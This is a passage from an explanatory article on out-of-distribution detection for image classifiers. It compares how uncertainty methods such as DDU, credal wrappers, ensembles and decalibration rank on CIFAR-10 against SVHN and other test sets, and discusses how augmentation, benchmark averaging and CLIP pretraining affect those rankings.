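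Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, changed the results further. With random cropping and padding, energy rejected 62.2% of the SVHN images and was the best score. With MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, it rejected 3.7% and was the worst. Across six augmentation settings, four different scores ranked first on SVHN, while on CIFAR-100 energy ranked first five times and the largest logit once. Szyc and colleagues conclude that with SVHN as the OOD set, the right augmentation can make almost any method look best.

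They also checked whether the choice of OOD test images could explain such changes by keeping one trained network fixed and repeatedly drawing random subsets of the images. The AUROCs moved by only a few tenths of a percentage point, and the ranks on SVHN did not change, except for the last two places in one experiment with a network trained on CIFAR-100. The instability therefore comes from training. The best method for the fixed CIFAR-10 network differed between test sets. One local outlier factor had the best AUROC on SVHN, 0.914, but only 0.627 on CIFAR-100. Energy had the best AUROC on CIFAR-100, 0.878, but came sixth on SVHN with 0.838.

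The stable order on CIFAR-100 does not hold in every study either. With that fixed network, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 0.587 on CIFAR-100, far below the softmax's 0.862, whereas Tajwar and colleagues had it ahead, 0.897 to 0.867. Augmentation may account for some of the difference. In Szyc and colleagues' experiments, the Mahalanobis score rejected 11.8% of the CIFAR-100 images without augmentation. With random affine changes, such as shifts and rotations, it rejected 39.3%, slightly more than the softmax.

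### Recent uncertainty methods on several sets

In papers from 2025 and 2026, researchers still train models on CIFAR-10 and use SVHN as one of several OOD sets. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that return a credal set, a set of plausible probability distributions, for each image. Its uncertainty score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. The score is high when some distributions in the set strongly favor one class and others spread probability across classes.

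The credal wrapper builds the set from the predictions of an ensemble. Decalibration, the method the paper introduces, needs only one network. It adds a constant to one class's logit and checks how much the likelihood of the training labels drops. The largest and smallest constants that keep the likelihood above a chosen fraction of its original value give a range of plausible probabilities for that class.

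The paper also tested two methods that do not produce credal sets. One is DDU, which fits a density to a classifier's features. The other is evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities. All the models are ResNet-18s:

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Places365 | FashionMNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDU | 0.973 | 0.873 | 0.969 | 0.892 | 0.969 |
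| Credal wrapper, 20 networks | 0.957 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.890 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.938 | 0.887 | 0.889 | 0.940 | 0.866 |
| Decalibration, best setting | 0.894 | 0.868 | 0.886 | 0.933 | 0.844 |

DDU is ahead of the credal wrapper on SVHN, Places365 and ImageNet but behind it on CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST. The three methods that use class probabilities keep the same order on all five sets, so their ranking on SVHN carries over to the other four, but a ranking that includes DDU does not.

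One possible reason is image processing. CIFAR-100's photographs are the same size as CIFAR-10's, but those in Places365 and ImageNet have to be shrunk, and a feature density might pick up traces of the shrinking. The paper did not test this. Comparing AUROCs can show whether a ranking transfers from one test set to another, but not why it fails to transfer, because the sets differ in several ways at once.

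The best value of decalibration's one setting, the required fraction of the likelihood, did carry over to other test sets. The AUROC was highest on all five sets when the fraction was 1, so tuning on any of them would have led to the same choice. When the fraction was 0.4, the AUROC was below 0.4 on all five, which is worse than chance.

The measure of disagreement also matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty. Each is the average loss avoided by knowing which of several plausible predictions is right, instead of using their average. The logarithmic loss gives the mutual information, and the Brier loss gives the average squared difference between each prediction and the average. The zero-one loss counts only whether the top class is right.

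Suppose one network assigns 0.9 to "cat" and 0.1 to "dog", and another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. Their average is 0.75 and 0.25. The mutual information is about 0.09 bits and the Brier measure is 0.045, but the zero-one measure is zero because both networks give "cat" the highest probability. It is zero for every image on which the networks have the same top class, however much their confidence differs, so many familiar and unfamiliar images can be tied.

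Mutual information had the highest AUROC on all three OOD sets, for all three methods of producing predictions. With an ensemble on SVHN, it reached 0.872, against 0.868 for the Brier measure and 0.776 for the zero-one measure. The best method varied by set. Ensembles led on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but a Laplace approximation led on Places365, with 0.863 against 0.856.

These three sets therefore give no evidence that the best of the three measures depends on the OOD set. The paper warns against calling mutual information the best in general, because an AUROC depends on both the quality of the measure and how the image sets differ. Other measures can also beat it on SVHN, as the generalised Hartley measure did in Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison. The credal wrapper, which also starts from an ensemble of ResNet-18s, reached 0.957 on SVHN with the difference between entropies. The gap of 0.085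 between the two ensemble results is larger than most gaps between methods in the table above, though the ensembles may differ in size.

The widest comparison is the *probly* benchmark, which gives near-OOD and far-OOD averages for 27 methods trained on CIFAR-10. A selection shows how similar the two orders are:

| Method | Near-OOD, CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD, CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD, ImageNet | Far-OOD, ImageNet |
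|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Single network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |

For CIFAR-10, the rankings of all 27 methods by near-OOD average and by far-OOD average have a rank correlation of about 0.97, much higher than the studies from 2021 and 2023 would suggest. Averaging over several sets probably helps, since it reduces the effect of any one set's peculiarities. Many of the methods also compute their scores from class probabilities, so a better classifier or a larger ensemble can improve them on every set at once. The AUROCs on the far sets also range widely, from 0.22 to 0.95, which makes it easy to tell good methods from bad ones. Methods with similar averages can still change places between the two rankings,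 as deep ensembles and DDU do.

The ranking of methods carries over less well to models trained on other images. For the 24 methods that *probly* also tested on ImageNet, the far-OOD rankings for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have a rank correlation of about 0.73. DDU scores 0.027 higher than a single ordinary network on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 but 0.096 lower on those for ImageNet. Results also differ between implementations. Decalibration averages only 0.600 on the far-OOD sets in *probly*, although its AUROC was at least 0.844 on each of the five sets in the paper that introduced it.

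### How much room is left on the pair

For ordinary classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 alone, SVHN is nearly solved, though methods still differ in their scores. DDU scored 0.973 in the 2026 paper by Hofman and colleagues, slightly below the 0.979 that Mukhoti and colleagues measured in 2021 with a larger network. Neither group was trying to set a record, so other training methods may do better.

Models that are also trained on other images have even less room to improve. Liu and colleagues' outlier-trained classifier had already reached 0.994 in 2020. That score belongs in a separate column from DDU's because the classifier was trained to be uncertain about other images.

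A score of 0.973 is 0.027 short of perfect, and the plain softmax gained about that much between the DUQ and DUE papers from a larger network and longer training. A gain of 0.01 on SVHN can therefore be credited to a new method only if the baseline has the same network, the same augmentation and several random starts. CIFAR-100 leaves more room for improvement, since the best AUROC in the 2026 table is 0.916.

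### Models pretrained on web images

The test assumes that the model has not been trained on images of house numbers. This holds for a network trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, but it is doubtful for models pretrained on large collections, such as CLIP, which learned to match web images with their captions. Photographs of front doors, street signs and shop numbers are common on the web, and SVHN itself has been public since 2011. Unless someone searches the pretraining data, nobody can rule out that it includes house numbers, or even SVHN's own crops.

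A high AUROC could then mean that the model recognises a house number and distinguishes it from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which is useful but different from detecting an unfamiliar image. Pretraining also does not guarantee a high AUROC, as Kirichenko and colleagues found when they trained a flow on ImageNet features.

With CLIP, the user also partly decides which classes are familiar. The model classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog", and Hofman and colleagues used it this way on CIFAR-10 without further training. CLIP reached 89.0% accuracy, and SigLIP-2, a later model of the same type, reached 93.9%. Adding "a photo of a house number" to the texts would make SVHN an eleventh class.

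The wording of the labels matters as much as the list. When Hofman and colleagues translated the labels into Swahili, CLIP's accuracy on the same photographs fell to 9.1%, about chance level, partly because Swahili has one word for both "bird" and "airplane". An uncertainty score computed from these comparisons would also change with the translation, although the image network and the pictures would not.
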